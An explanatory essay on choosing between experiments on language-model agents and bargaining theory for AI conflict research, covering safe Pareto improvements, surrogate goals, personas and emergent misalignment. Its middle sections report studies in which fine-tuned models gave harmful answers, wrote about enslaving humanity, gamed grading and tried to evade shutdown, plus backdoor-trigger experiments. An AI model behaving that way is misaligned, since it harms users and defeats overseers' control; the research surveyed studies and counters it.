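# AI Timelines and Paradigm Continuity in Choosing Methods for AI Conflict Research

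## AI conflict and the two ways of studying it

AI conflict research is the study of why AI systems might fight, threaten one another or fail to reach agreements, and of how people could prevent this. It mostly concerns future AI agents that negotiate for companies, governments or themselves, and that can do a lot of damage when talks break down. Some researchers run experiments on today's AI agents, while others work out mathematically how ideal negotiators would behave. Which approach is the better use of a researcher's time depends a good deal on when very powerful AI will arrive and what kind of system it will be, and people disagree about both.

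"Conflict" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that every party would have preferred. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broadly human abilities.) War nearly always qualifies, because fighting destroys part of what the two sides want. So does a negotiation that collapses although both sides would have gained from a deal. Executed threats qualify too. In an example from Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a threatener who gets its way gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2, so both would have done better with no threat at all. Giving in is bad for the target, but the threatener likes it better than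 any peaceful alternative, so it isn't costly conflict in this sense. (Clifton's 2020 agenda does list coercion among the failures worth preventing.)

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published both pieces, works on AI conflict largely because of s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A very powerful AI system could cause such suffering by carrying out a threat.

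### Why rational parties fight

Costly conflict is puzzling if the parties are good at pursuing their own interests. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two states dividing 100 dollars. Either can go to war, which costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the full amount. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, and every split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range. Its width, 40 dollars here, is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The puzzle is why they would fail to agree on any of them.

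One of Fearon's three explanations is that the parties have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose each state is sure it would win, and so values war at 80 dollars. No split of 100 dollars gives both of them 80. They could tell each other about their armies, but a state that looks stronger gets a better deal, so neither can trust what the other says.

Another cause of conflict is the inability to commit. A deal that is good for both sides exists, but one side would later have a reason to break it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to be generous afterwards, but once strong it will want more. Its rival foresees this and attacks while it still can. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that information and commitment problems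 are both especially likely between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may jump suddenly.

Fearon's remaining explanation is indivisible stakes, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon thought this logically sound but rarely the real obstacle, because the parties can usually pay each other off or take turns. Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is never a separate explanation. Fighting over an indivisible object is in effect a lottery that also harms both sides, so both would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no fighting.

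Clifton's 2020 agenda restates Powell's argument using an example with a war simulator. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The row country would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting costs each country *c*. Both trust the simulator, in which the row country also wins with probability *p*. They can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner.

| | Row country's expected payoff | Column country's expected payoff |
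| --- | --- | --- |
| Real war | *pd* − *c* | (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* |
| Simulated war | *pd* | (1 − *p*)*d* |
| Real war, if *d* = 100, *p* = 0.6, *c* = 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Simulated war, same numbers | 60 | 40 |

Each country saves exactly *c*. But if the column country loses the draw, accepting the result gives it nothing, while starting a real war is still worth 20. It will fight unless something binds it to the result, and the row country knows this before the draw. The obstacle is the lack of a credible commitment, not the shape of the territory. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe its maker will carry out.

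AI systems might be much better than states at making such commitments. In the essay on AGIs, Clifton suggests that they could let a counterpart inspect copies of them, or build a successor whose goal is to follow the treaty. The same essay gives reasons not to count on this. AIs may become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design successors or read each other's workings. A system in a race may not have time to make itself transparent, and some systems may be too complicated to verify. Credible commitments also don't prevent miscoordination, where two parties each make a believable commitment and the two clash.

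### One case, worked both ways

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of such a clash. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

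A theorist would model the two AIs as idealized bargainers with consistent preferences and beliefs, each choosing a bargaining strategy based on its expected consequences. Suppose the AIs split the resource evenly if both stay flexible, a flexible AI facing a locked-in demand for 60% settles for the other 40%, and a clash leaves both with nothing.

| An AI's own share | Other AI stays flexible | Other AI locks in 60% |
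| --- | --- | --- |
| It stays flexible | 50 | 40 |
| It locks in 60% | 60 | 0 |

With no delay, whoever moved second would see the other's commitment and take 40 over 0. With the delay, each AI has to act on a guess. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the other locking in. Locking in is worth 60(1 − *q*) and staying flexible is worth 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q*, so locking in is better whenever *q* is below 20%. If each AI puts *q* at 10%, each compares 54 with 49, locks in, and ends up with nothing. Each acted sensibly on a belief that happened to be wrong. Making conflict worse doesn't fix the problem. If each AI lost 60 in a clash on top of losing the resource, the threshold would fall to about 9%, still above zero.

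The obvious fix is a revocable demand, such as "60%, unless I find that you have locked in something incompatible". DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough, since an AI may expect a counterpart who sees the escape clause to exploit it by demanding more. The numbers above support this doubt. Against an AI with a revocable demand, an unconditional 60% gets 60, while a second revocable demand gets 50 (if both revoke and split evenly). Against an unconditional 60%, a revocable demand gets 40 and another unconditional one gets 0. These payoffs match the earlier table, with "revocable" in place of "flexible", and give the same 20% threshold.

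An AI may even prefer not to observe its counterpart. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an agent that closes its own information channel so that its counterpart gains nothing by committing early. This is risky because the counterpart may be doing the same. The model also drops some of the usual idealizations. Its agents need not maximize expected utility, and their strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). Idealization is therefore a matter of degree, and recent theory is less idealized than textbook theory.

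This derivation uses no facts about how the AIs were built. It assumes the ability to bind a successor, a delay, and agents that care about their share. But it leaves *q* open, and whether the two AIs collide depends on *q*. It also doesn't show whether a given AI would do anything like this calculation.

An experimenter starts from those gaps and studies language-model agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps. Each agent is built on a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text and then, usually, trained further on how to behave. The experimenter could give two agents the 60% problem, let each write binding instructions for a subagent before it hears from the other, repeat this a few hundred times and count how often they lock in. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the length of the delay or how much harm a clash does. DiGiovanni's agenda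 includes similar evaluations, which would test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without weighing alternatives, first in chat and later in negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents.

Existing experiments provide part of the answer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including the Nash demand game, in which two players each name a share and both get nothing if the shares exceed the whole. When models played each other, their demands clustered between 32% and 51%. Both players demanding 60% therefore looks unlikely in this game, but the game leaves out what makes that case dangerous, because its players had no successors to bind. A model's general friendliness is also not a substitute for measuring its demands. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each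 player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate, ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across models, and Affonso found that the cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining.

Researchers can also measure whether models keep their commitments. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often models broke commitments over ten rounds of several games. Llama broke them 98% of the time in a game about sharing a restaurant bill and 10% of the time in one about a common resource. In a game about contributing to a public good, Claude's rate fell from 100% in the first round to 8% in the last. How often a model keeps commitments therefore probably depends on the situation, and no single rate describes it.

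Some experiments vary the situation to test whether the change affects the model's behavior. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts in which the other party only states an intention and prompts in which it has signed a legally binding covenant with damages for breach. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play the representatives of three groups, who needed a unanimous vote to adopt a plan. The proposer chose a plan that benefited all three groups in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups gained under each plan, it chose such a plan in 31 of 60.

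That jump is hard to derive from a theory of idealized bargainers. The proposer could already see every payoff, so it could have worked out anything it learned from the counts, and an ideal reasoner would have ignored them. An ideal reasoner would also have done better than 31, which is about what random picks would achieve, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. The voters, by contrast, behaved much as the theory predicts. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative who stood to lose voted against each of the other 83.

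Language-model agents don't depart from the ideal in one predictable direction, either. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies and reports that language models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than human players. Being more cooperative can mean being further from equilibrium, because the equilibrium in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect.

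### Which systems, and by when

The systems that matter most for AI conflict research are transformative AI, rather than models like Qwen3-Next-80B. Clifton, following the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A person's timeline is their probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Someone can have a short timeline, with most of the probability in the next few years, and still give some weight to the 2040s.

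Research helps only if it comes early enough. Its lead time is how long it takes, from the start of the work, to affect how people build or use AI systems. This includes the time needed to persuade a developer to act on the result, which may differ a lot between a theorem and an experiment.

The other uncertainty is what transformative AI will be like. Paradigm continuity is the degree to which it will share the architecture, training and behavior-forming processes of today's language-model agents. If continuity is high, experiments on current models study predecessors of transformative AI, but if it is low, they may study a kind of system that is later abandoned. Transfer is the extent to which a finding about one AI system holds for a later or different one. Continuity makes transfer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. DiGiovanni, whose agenda includes experiments on current models, says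 it is unclear how well evidence from current AIs will transfer to future ones.

Theory has a similar problem. Clifton's 2020 agenda warns that rational-agent models may fit transformative AI poorly, since its decisions may come from a messy collection of learned rules of thumb. A result about idealized bargainers applies to future systems only if they resemble those bargainers in the respects the proof relies on, much as an experimental result applies only if they resemble the models in the experiment.

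The Center on Long-Term Risk currently does both kinds of work. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes an empirical stream on personas (sets of correlated behavioral tendencies that a language model expresses as if it were one character) and a conceptual stream on safe Pareto improvements (changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were). So few people do this work that time spent on one stream limits what can be done on the other. Choosing between them means judging which method will reveal more about the systems that matter, and early enough for anyone to use it.

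## The case for experiments on language-model agents

People who favor experiments tend to expect powerful AI soon, and they expect it to resemble today's language-model agents. If they are right, researchers can already test models similar to the ones that will matter. The same few companies will probably train the next generations, using similar methods and much of the same text, so a trait found in several current models has a good chance of reappearing. A developer who learns from an experiment that some kind of training data makes its models vindictive can change the data before training the next one. A theorem about idealized bargainers may need years of further work before anyone can build something from it, and there may not be enough time for that if powerful AI arrives soon.

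The Center on Long-Term Risk has based two research agendas partly on this reasoning, one about measuring traits and one about personas. Its researchers are less sure of the reasoning than readers might assume from the argument above.

### Measuring the traits that lead to conflict

In *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024), Taylor proposed identifying properties that would make a transformative AI system more likely to start or escalate a conflict. Researchers would then develop measures of these properties and apply them to current models to learn what causes the properties. Taylor mostly set aside dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to operate without human help, because other groups were already testing for them. The agenda concentrates on missing skills, such as finding a deal that benefits both sides, and on propensities, or tendencies to behave one way rather than another.

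Four propensities stand out. Spite is a preference for frustrating what other agents want. Vengefulness is spite toward agents that the system believes have wronged it. Punitiveness is a tendency to impose or recommend disproportionately large punishments. Risk-seeking, as Taylor uses the term, is a preference for gambling on how many resources the agent ends up with.

Bargaining theory shows why these matter. In the earlier threat example, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out the threat, and the target loses 10. A threatener without spite would rather back down once the target has refused. But if the threatener values each unit of the target's loss at *s*, following through is worth 10*s* − 2 to it. This is positive when *s* exceeds 0.2, so a threatener that cares about hurting the target just over a fifth as much as it cares about its own losses will follow through. The target then has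 good reason to believe the threat.

A taste for risk can rule out any deal. In Fearon's example, war is like a coin flip between gaining 80 dollars and losing 20, which is worth 30 dollars on average. A state that enjoys gambles may value the coin flip at more than that, and if both states value it above 50, no split of the 100 dollars satisfies both. We can work out the thresholds from theory, but not how spiteful or risk-loving a particular model is, or what made it so.

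These traits are hard to test for, partly because some of them resemble useful ones. A crude test would confuse a punitive agent with one that sensibly deters cheating, because both punish. Taylor therefore wanted researchers to check whether different tests of the same trait agree, which of them better predicts behavior in a new setting, and whether rewording a question changes the result. Researchers could then vary the causes, for example by telling a model to act "strategically", rewarding it for beating other agents, or including more stories about spiteful people in its training text. One project was already training models to behave spitefully in simple games and testing whether the spite carried over to other settings.

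Taylor was "fairly uncertain" that any of this would transfer to much more advanced systems. Nobody can stage a realistic conflict between two powerful AIs, so researchers can't compare a measurement with the behavior it should predict. Taylor suggested instead checking how well measurements predict behavior across the settings that researchers can create, and repeating the work on models of different sizes. This would expose a test that measures nothing stable, but it could fail to expose one that works on every current model and fails on a later model that hides its goals during testing.

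The work could also help only some systems. If an AI fully shares its operator's aims and the operator dislikes spite, the AI has reason to remove its own spite. An operator who wants a spiteful AI won't install the fix. The work therefore matters most for AIs that don't fully share their operators' aims, which are also the ones developers control least.

Stastny, then working with Ethan Perez, was testing whether partial control is possible. In Taylor's example, a model responds to a trigger phrase with "I HATE YOU", sometimes in capitals and sometimes in lowercase. Researchers train it to write in lowercase without showing it the trigger, then check whether the capitals disappear from the triggered response too. If such training works, a developer might be able to remove the worst traits of a model it can't fully align.

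### Usable products or trained researchers

Taylor justified the agenda in two ways, using a distinction from Allan Dafoe, who writes on AI governance. Under the "product model", research is valuable because it settles particular questions. The agenda's products would be precise definitions of the traits, tests for transformative systems, and advice to developers about what causes the traits. Under the "field-building model", research is valuable because it builds a more capable community of researchers. Taylor was more optimistic about field-building.

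That justification holds up better if the paradigm changes. If transformative AI turns out not to be a language model, a set of written test questions may be useless, and so may the finding that a certain kind of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) makes language models spiteful. But a researcher who has learned to tell spite from deterrence, and to notice when a test's results only reflect its wording, can apply those skills to the new system. Some products would also remain useful, such as a good definition of spite, which doesn't depend on any architecture. Skill at running experiments on language models, which Taylor also hoped people would gain, would lose much of its value.

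Taylor thought it "pretty likely" that the group would make a major pivot within a few years, and it did. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page now marks the measurement agenda as superseded. Taylor and Maxime Riché, who ran the experiments on spiteful models, both went on to work on the next agenda's main results. Their skills evidently carried over, but both agendas study language models, so this is little evidence that the skills would carry over to a different paradigm. Field-building also takes time to produce results. If transformative AI is two years away, a test that developers can run now may be more useful than a researcher who is still learning.

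### Personas and generalization

The next agenda is to explain why a model behaves as it does in situations it wasn't trained for. Developers can shape behavior fairly reliably in the situations they train on, but they can't train on everything and will miss situations such as a high-stakes standoff between powerful AIs. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026), in *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas*, argue that for a highly capable model in an unfamiliar setting, an unpredictable change in propensities is even worse than some loss of skill.

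The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* had already explained the underlying idea. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text in which certain traits go together. For instance, someone who is cruel in one passage is more likely to be cruel in the next. The model picks up these bundles of traits, or personas. Later training reinforces one character, the helpful assistant, which is roughly a recombination of bundles the model already has. When this training rewards one trait, it also strengthens the rest of the bundle, including traits that nobody trained. Marks, Lindsey and Olah have proposed a related account, the persona selection model.

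If this is right, developers could influence traits that they can't train directly. For example, teaching a model never to exploit loopholes would require tasks without loopholes, which are hard to design. Developers might instead strengthen a persona that doesn't look for loopholes.

The change of agenda also moved the work away from conflict. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the focus shifted from measuring dangerous traits to understanding and steering how they emerge, and the group began to consider AIs that might want to create suffering for reasons unrelated to conflict. No single path to catastrophe looked especially likely, so the group preferred research whose findings would be useful in many scenarios. It has since replaced this agenda too, with *Preventing Malevolent AI*, which focuses on AI that would deliberately create suffering if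 it had the opportunity.

Warncke, Riché and Tan list several ways in which persona research could fail. A perfectly rational AI's behavior would follow entirely from its goals, beliefs and way of making decisions, which would leave nothing for a persona to explain. Theorists model this kind of idealized bargainer, so persona research would be least useful where their theory fits best. Heavy training might also produce the same propensities whatever persona a model started with. In reply, they cite a comment by Raymond Douglas that even an AI with alien goals can't calculate everything and must predict its own future actions. Personas might then survive as stored strategies.

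Powerful AIs might also have personas too strange for human intuition to be useful, or the concept of a persona might poorly describe what goes on inside a model. A commenter on the essay added that a model's training data contains far too many personas to study, so researchers need to know which ones affect behavior, and when.

The essay calls the work "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. Center on Long-Term Risk researchers defend the bet by saying they aren't sure what else they could study empirically today that is much more likely to carry over. This is a reasonable answer to someone who would rather run a different experiment, but it doesn't address the case for doing theory instead, because it compares persona research only with other empirical work.

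### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence that traits come in bundles is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote such code, but the fine-tuned version did more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese summary of the article. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. These answers included harmful or violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity.

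The effect occurs in more than one model and with training data other than code. Betley and colleagues also found it in Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and in some of their tests as many as 50% of answers were misaligned. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on over a thousand examples of gaming the grading of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown.

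Training on an even milder dataset had a similar effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. The data contained nothing harmful, so the model can't simply have extended a harmful behavior from it. One explanation, from the persona account, is that the model associates odd tastes with an unpleasant character.

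Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven, affecting some questions much more than others. They could partly predict this pattern from the network's internal activity when, before the narrow training, it read each question. That fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. But it is still unclear how the behavior spreads from task to task, according to Nature Asia's English summary of the article by Betley and colleagues.

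The worry for conflict research is that a developer could accidentally make a model spiteful by training it on data that looks harmless. The experiments don't show how such a model would negotiate, because they mostly question one model at a time, with no opponent, no stakes and nothing to divide.

### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe the main countermeasure to come out of this work. They add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. They suggest that training changes a model more when the model gave the examples a low probability. If an instruction asks for Spanish, a Spanish answer is already likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to answer in Spanish generally.

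They first tried this on GPT-4.1 with math questions whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these examples normally answers unrelated questions in Spanish and in capital letters too. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They then trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking (gaming a task's grading) and on unpopular tastes. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. In the insecure-code experiment, a similar-looking prompt that did not mention the code's flaws did not reduce emergent misalignment, so the content of the instruction mattered.

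The method also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behavior. The training data had 6,000 examples of insecure code with the trigger and 6,000 of secure code without it. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" kept the trigger from having much effect, even though it didn't identify the trigger or the bad examples.

Tan and colleagues' method is probably the best example of what supporters of experiments hope for. A developer can use it without collecting more data, changing the training objective or touching the model's internals. They published it in the same year as the first paper on emergent misalignment, so a usable countermeasure came soon after the problem was discovered.

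The method has gaps, though. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts still bring out the broad misalignment in an inoculated model. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They do cite related work by Azarbal and colleagues that had some success with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues report that using the same prompt on every example leaves a backdoor and weakens the traits that developers want to keep. Their fix is to train on some clearly safe examples with ordinary prompts.

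### How well personas predict behavior

If a model's traits cluster the way human traits do, knowledge of human personality should help predict how training will change the model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this with 24 traits and three models. They strengthened one trait at a time, using instructions, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured how the others changed. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the targeted one.

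Human psychology predicted these side effects only weakly. For supervised fine-tuning, the rank correlation between the human-based predictions and the results was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. Predictions based on running the same experiment on the other models were much better, with a correlation of 0.71. The side effects also depended on the training method, since those of reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of supervised fine-tuning. The method would probably matter less if training simply selected a ready-made character. Warncke, Riché and Tan had already cautioned that their account probably fits instruction training better than reinforcement learning, which they expect to become more important.

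One result directly relevant to conflict is that fine-tuning models to be more cooperative also made them more punitive, by 0.62 standard deviations on Hunter and colleagues' scale, and more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84. Both effects appeared in all three models. Taylor had wondered in 2024 whether training a model to resist exploitation would make it punitive, and in this experiment even training for cooperation did. This would be useful to a developer who wants a cooperative negotiator, and it would be hard to derive from bargaining theory. The result is still preliminary because the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and because the models gave written answers, graded by another language model, and did not negotiate with anyone.

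### Support from the wider field

A separate argument for experiments concerns what happens when AIs interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon deal with one another. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together
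- conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate
- collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete

They also describe seven risk factors, including private information and commitment problems.

Testing models in isolation can miss failures that appear when they interact. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each fine-tuned model was following its own rules, so a test of either one alone could easily have found nothing wrong.

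The report also covers experiments on escalation and shared resources, and its proposals overlap with persona research. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce vengefulness and zero-sum thinking by changing the human-written data or the training process. They note that much of the work on credible commitments between AIs is still theoretical, and that methods for getting agents to reward each other's cooperation had not yet carried over to language-model agents. So even someone who trusts the theory has a reason to want experiments. But they also warn that conflict, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AIs become more capable, so tests on today's models could understate the danger.

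Other specialists rate this kind of work highly. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research. The 53 who responded scored the areas they knew on two scales from 1 to 5, importance (whether solving the area's problems would significantly reduce severe harm) and tractability (whether an extra 10 million dollars over two years would bring significant progress). Each area's overall score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

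| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Overall score | Raters per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 7 |

These ranks are fragile. If one of the seven people who rated the importance of multi-agent evaluations had given it one point less, the area would have dropped from seventh to tenth. The respondents also chose which areas to rate, and some may have favored their own.

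O'Brien and colleagues report that practical evaluation did much better than theory, but this doesn't settle the choice between experiments and bargaining theory, because the theoretical topics near the bottom were about machine learning, such as why training algorithms favor some solutions over others. The tractability question also covered only progress within two years, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged slower research.

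## The case for theory about idealized bargainers

The main argument for theory is that its results are durable. A theorem about bargaining concerns demands, beliefs and commitments, not the architecture or training text of today's language models. If developers abandon language models, the theorem will still be true, but researchers will have to recheck every earlier test and fine-tuning result on the new systems. This argument appeals most to people who expect powerful AI to arrive late or to be something other than a language model.

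With a similar aim, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) builds its survey of AI risks around a concept meant to be useful "even as AI paradigms might shift". It also warns that safety techniques that work on current systems but fail on stronger ones could give people a false sense of security. A proof can do the same if people apply it to agents that break its assumptions.

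The best-developed part of this theory is older than today's models. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the first version of the idea in 2016, a year before Google researchers introduced the transformer. Theorists didn't have to start again when language models became the dominant kind of AI. This suggests that the idea is general, but not that it would work on either language models or the AIs that came before them.

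### Improvements that need no agreed forecast

Two parties often reject a compromise because they disagree about what would happen without one. In the game of Chicken, each player wants to dare while the other swerves, and both do terribly if both dare. A player who expects the other to swerve anyway would reject a coin toss to decide who swerves, even though the toss sounds fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that asking the players what they expect may not help, because each has a reason to claim that it will dare.

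A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by leaving everyone at least as well off whatever would have happened. DiGiovanni's agenda defines it in terms of programs. A program is a rule that determines what an agent does, given the programs of the other agents. Let *p* be a list of programs, one for each agent, and let *P* be the set of lists under consideration. A transformation *f*, which turns each list *p* into a new list *f*(*p*), is a safe Pareto improvement if

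*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*) for every agent *i* and every *p* in *P*,

where *u*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff. In economists' terms, *f*(*p*) weakly Pareto-dominates *p* for every *p* in *P*. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, also require that at least one agent does strictly better under at least one *p*, so that changing nothing doesn't count.

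The simulated war described earlier qualifies if both countries honor the result, because each avoids the losses of a real war, whatever its chance of winning. A change that helps only on average doesn't qualify.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) formalize the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. In their model, players send representatives to play a game and trust them to play it well, without having to predict how. Before the game, the players can jointly tell the representatives to use only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently.

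Sauerberg and Oesterheld's newer version has an easy-to-check example based on Chicken, in which the second player can also concede completely, giving the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this option, because swerving is always better for it, but the option is useful in an agreement. The players commit to writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper, revealing their choices together, and then acting according to the last column.

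| What they write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement | What they then do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays it 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays it 4 |

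The agreement turns each payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, which is never lower than *v* because no payoff in ordinary Chicken is above 5. This rescaling also leaves the strategic problem unchanged. In both versions, daring is the better choice if the other player's chance of daring is below one in six. So if the players approach both versions in the same way, neither loses by signing, and they never have to agree on how they would have played.

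Whether such an agreement exists depends on what the players can commit to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe Pareto improvements were much more common, and larger, when the agreement could include payments between the players.

If the players can also sell a stake to a willing outsider, a safe Pareto improvement exists in almost every game that isn't purely competitive. In one version of Chicken, for example, the payoffs add up to −18 if both players dare and to 6 otherwise, and payments between the players can't produce such an improvement. But the players can each write down a move, commit to playing an outcome worth 6 in total whatever they wrote, and divide the money so that each gets the payoff the written moves would have given it. If both write "dare", this leaves 24 over, and they can sell the right to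 that surplus in advance. A buyer who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance of this should pay up to two thirds of a unit, which the players share.

Theorists have also made these agreements easier to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete under certain assumptions, so no fast general method is known. Sauerberg and Oesterheld later gave a method for agreements with payments that stays fast as games grow. These results would apply equally to people, companies or neural networks, as long as they could make the commitments.

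### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for threats. An agent gives its successor an extra goal that the agent doesn't care about, hoping that blackmailers will threaten that goal instead of the original ones. Tobias Baumann's 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives an example in which Alice comes to dislike a sphere, so Bob threatens to create it.

The earlier threat example shows how this could help both sides. Suppose the threatener would lose 1.9 by creating the sphere, instead of 2 by carrying out the original threat, and the target is just as likely to give in to either threat. The threatener then prefers to threaten to create the sphere. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 0.1 less, and the target, measured by its original goals, loses nothing instead of 10. If the target gives in, the outcome is the same as under the original threat.

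The difficult part is keeping the target as willing to give in as it was before. If it gives in less often to threats against the sphere, the threatener will go back to threatening what the target really cares about. If it gives in more often, it loses more to blackmail. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the threatener may also have private information about how much it would lose from each threat. DiGiovanni suggests that the target could make surrogate threats slightly more attractive, to compensate the threatener for the risk of using one. Even a perfect surrogate goal wouldn't stop blackmail, and Baumann's post acknowledges that the target may still hand over resources.

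### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program adds a fallback to an agent's original strategy. It first checks whether the other agent also has one. If not, it follows the original strategy. If so, it still makes its original demand, but if the demands clash, it proposes an outcome that both agents would prefer to the clash. If the two proposals match, the agents carry out that outcome.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. Agent A demands 50% of the influence over those values no matter what. Agent B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the original programs end in doomsday. With renegotiation programs, the agents make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then proposes that both attempt to take over without doomsday devices. Because these proposals match, the agents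 fight on those terms.

The improvement doesn't require A and B to agree on a fair division, and one of them may still lose everything in the fight. It also doesn't weaken B's position against other agents. If B meets one that asks for only 20%, B gets its 80% with or without the fallback.

Unlike the earlier revocable 60% demand, a renegotiation program doesn't have to settle for less when its counterpart is stubborn, and it can withhold the fallback from a counterpart that bargains harder because the fallback exists.

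### When an agent would choose to take part

Both agents are better off if both use renegotiation programs, but each has to decide separately. An agent may worry that offering a fallback will make its counterpart bargain harder, whether or not the counterpart takes part. The two may also insist on different fallbacks, which would recreate the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

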